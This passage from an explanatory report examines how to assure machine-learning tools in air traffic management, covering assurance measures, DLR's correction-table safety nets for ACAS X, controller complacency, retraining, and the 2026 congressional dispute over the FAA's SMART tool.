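Asaadi and colleagues built the model from simulated taxiing in clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. They trained 280 decision trees to relate images to the nine bands. The original taxiing system had no known test for unusual images, but they included one in the model because their earlier work had shown that such images could mislead the neural network. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) treat this as a general weakness of learned components, which may operate in environments unlike those in their training data.

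An assurance measure is the output of a model fitted to data, so it needs testing too. This one drew on the same simulated environments as the neural network, which limits what it can show about conditions such as taxiing at night. The researchers designed the model to give a uniform distribution for the true offset when the data is unfamiliar. If that means an equal probability for each of the nine bands, the measure would be 7/9, or about 78%, even though the model has no useful information about the aircraft's position. Unfamiliar data alone would therefore never trigger an alarm set at 75%. Weighting the bands by width would help. The seven inner bands cover only 4 metres, so on a runway 30 metres wide the measure would fall to about 13%.

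Asaadi and colleagues want assurance measures to form part of a dynamic assurance case, which changes along with the system. They separate the parts that change quickly from those that change slowly. Software can update and act on the measures during a mission, but the written argument has to convince people, so Asaadi and colleagues would revise it at fixed points between missions. The 2020 paper develops the measures and leaves the dynamic updates to later work.

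A control centre never finishes its mission, but it could tie the revisions to the 28-day cycle on which aeronautical data already change. For the 737 predictor, the software might calculate the probability that the predicted level will stay within 500 feet of the true one for the next two minutes, and withdraw the prediction when that probability falls below 90%. Every 28 days, the safety team would check whether the probabilities had matched the outcomes. If they had matched until November but not since, the team would have to correct the predictor or exclude winter from the claim.

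### A safety net around a neural network

In ATM, a safety net is usually an automatic alert that serves as a late defence against collision. On the ground, short-term conflict alert warns the controller when radar tracks show that two aircraft may soon lose separation. In the cockpit, the collision avoidance system TCAS II issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. These alerts can catch some of a learned planning tool's errors, but they leave less time to act.

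Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use "safety net" in a more specific sense. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), it means a table of corrections added to a neural network so that the combination reproduces a known set of answers exactly. Their example is ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II. ACAS X selects its advice from a table that needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but the latest flight management computers they cite have 512 megabytes. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

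To build the safety net, the researchers run the trained network on every entry in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network's answer differs. In operation, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and looks for a correction. It uses the network's answer only if there is none. Christensen and colleagues built one safety net for turns and another for climbs and descents, both from simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

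| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the flight management computer. But the one for climbs and descents has a 2.23% error rate, so it has to store roughly 800,000 corrections, which take up over 99% of its memory. A more accurate network would make the table smaller without changing the guarantee, since the table corrects every remaining error. Training took about 77 hours for the turns and 269 for the climbs and descents. A lookup averages less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

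The system is guaranteed to give the same advice as the original table for every situation in the table. This does not establish that the original advice was right. The guarantee also does not cover situations between entries, which the system rounds to the nearest entry, whereas the original system interpolated. The table for turns has 41 bearings, which would be 9 degrees apart if they were evenly spaced, so the software could misplace another aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At the table's longest range, 56,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 4,400 feet.

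The simplified versions also leave out much of the real problem. In the version for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. The researchers estimate that each part of a full version would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in theirs. They present the result as a demonstration of the method and warn against using its memory figures to estimate the size of a certified system.

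This kind of safety net needs a correct answer for every possible input. ACAS X has these answers because its designers calculated the table before anyone trained a network. No such table exists for a trajectory predictor, and a provider that already knew the correct descent for every future 737 flight would not need the predictor. The provider could still list conditions in which the predictor has failed, such as one airline's flights on one arrival route, and use BADA for those. That would be worthwhile, but it would protect controllers only from errors already found.

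### Whether the controller will catch the error

A provider may argue that an undetected error in the software does little harm because the controller will notice it. To use this argument in a safety case, the provider has to know how often controllers notice errors made by a tool that has been right for months. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency about automation in 2010 and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, does not go away with simple practice, and appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a busy sector.

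In the fault tree for the invented conflict tool, the tool's limit became ten times stricter when controllers missed 1 in 10 of its misses instead of 1 in 100. The team could measure that rate in a simulator by suppressing some of the tool's warnings and counting how many of the conflicts controllers found for themselves. To show with 95% confidence that controllers miss fewer than 1 in 10, the team would need 29 conflicts with none missed, or about 300 to show that they miss fewer than 1 in 100.

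Putting 29 suppressed warnings into one afternoon would spoil the test, because the controller would quickly learn to distrust the tool. If the real tool misses 1 encounter in 10,000 and a controller handles 20 encounters a shift, that controller would face one miss every 500 shifts, or more than two years of work. A realistic test would therefore need at least 29 participants, each given a long run of correct warnings followed by a single failure. The team should also give the same encounters to controllers working without the tool, since some conflicts are hard for anybody to spot.

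Controllers can also accept bad advice. A provider can study this more easily from records of which suggestions they accepted, but an acceptance rate of 98% could mean either that the suggestions are excellent or that nobody is checking them. Suppose experts later review a sample and judge 5% of the suggestions to be bad. Controllers rejected only 2% of all suggestions, so even if every rejected suggestion was bad, they accepted at least three-fifths of the bad ones. The provider would then have good reason not to count human review as a strong safeguard.

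### Retraining and learning from live traffic

When a predictor has become less accurate, developers will usually want to retrain it on recent flights. The new version needs new evidence, but some of the old case still applies:

| Part of the case | What the team has to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and safety objectives | Confirm that controllers still use the tool as the analysis assumed |
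| Data | Show that the new recordings are correct and cover the domain |
| Accuracy and stated uncertainty | Repeat the tests on flights that neither version used for training |
| Software | Keep the evidence for unchanged code, and retest the converted model on the operational hardware |
| Monitor and fallback | Set the alarm levels again and repeat the handover tests |
| Controllers | Explain what has changed, particularly where the old version had known weaknesses |

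When a team replaces a network, it can easily forget a table of corrections like the one for ACAS X. The table lists the old network's mistakes, so the team has to run the new network on every entry and rebuild the table. Otherwise the new network's mistakes would go uncorrected.

A new version can be better on average and still make errors that the old one did not, as with the move from BADA to a learned predictor. Suppose the old predictor was wrong by more than 500 feet on 60 of 2,000 test descents, and the new one on 45. The new version may have corrected 40 of the old errors and introduced 25 others. Controllers may have learned to be careful in the 40 cases, but they have no reason yet to be careful in the 25, so the team should examine those flights individually before the release.

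A predictor that learns continuously changes too quickly for the team to test each version. If it updates after each of 200 descents a day, it goes through 2,000 versions in the ten days it takes to collect a new test set of 2,000 flights. By then, the version the team meant to test has been replaced, so the team never has the evidence regulators want about the version in service. Asaadi and colleagues also warn that learning in operation can invalidate an assurance case that a regulator has already accepted.

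Learning during operation can also make a good conflict detector worse. Controllers prevent the conflicts it warns of, so it could learn to treat correct warnings as false alarms and gradually give fewer of them.

Developers can use live data without these problems if the learned part stays fixed. The particle filter that Pepper and colleagues use for climbs and descents changes the weights of its candidate models at each radar update, but not the candidates themselves. The team can therefore test the whole procedure, including how it adapts, on recorded flights before approval.

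### The dispute over SMART

Throughout the autumn of 2026, American lawmakers asked the FAA for evidence about SMART, the tool it uses to plan traffic flow hours, days or weeks ahead. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA claims slightly more in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, which says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart and that SMART "helps them do that", but gives no evidence of this benefit. Even if the FAA claims only that SMART reduces delays, it still has to show that a bad recommendation would not send too much traffic into one sector.

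In a letter of 9 October, lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had answered their questions (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the agency had completed a formal safety risk assessment, how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data, which measurements would determine whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded, and whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override. Sources had told them that some frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The controllers' union said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

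Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance standards. They feared, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Hallucination is mainly a fault of generative models, and the FAA describes SMART as predictive, so ordinary forecasting errors seem the more likely danger.

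On 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion, 24 House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" (CNA, *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool nationally*) and asked for the data behind the decision. They also raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. Their letter mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which lasted nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to that telecommunications failure because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing of the ground stop, three days after the expansion, is weak evidence of any connection.

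Officials have mostly replied by describing SMART's limited role. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford, the FAA's administrator, had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. But a week later, Beyer backed the call for a pause and asked for independently verified testing. MeriTalk reports that at the hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA had expanded SMART because people in the industry wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region, which is evidence of demand rather than a test result.

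The FAA's published results concern efficiency. The 180 rerouted flights averaged fewer than four a day, and the FAA credits SMART with saving nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These figures do not include how many recommendations staff rejected or how many accepted ones caused problems elsewhere. Even if all 180 changes were harmless and independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 60 such changes causes harm. The FAA does not appear to have published a safety assessment or validation results for SMART.

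Bedford gave the committee an example that the FAA could turn into a test. Nineteen flights to Reagan National Airport had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and he said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The agency could replay that day using only the data planners had at the time, and see what SMART would have recommended. It should also replay days when a similar storm missed the airport, to count how many flights SMART would have rerouted unnecessarily.
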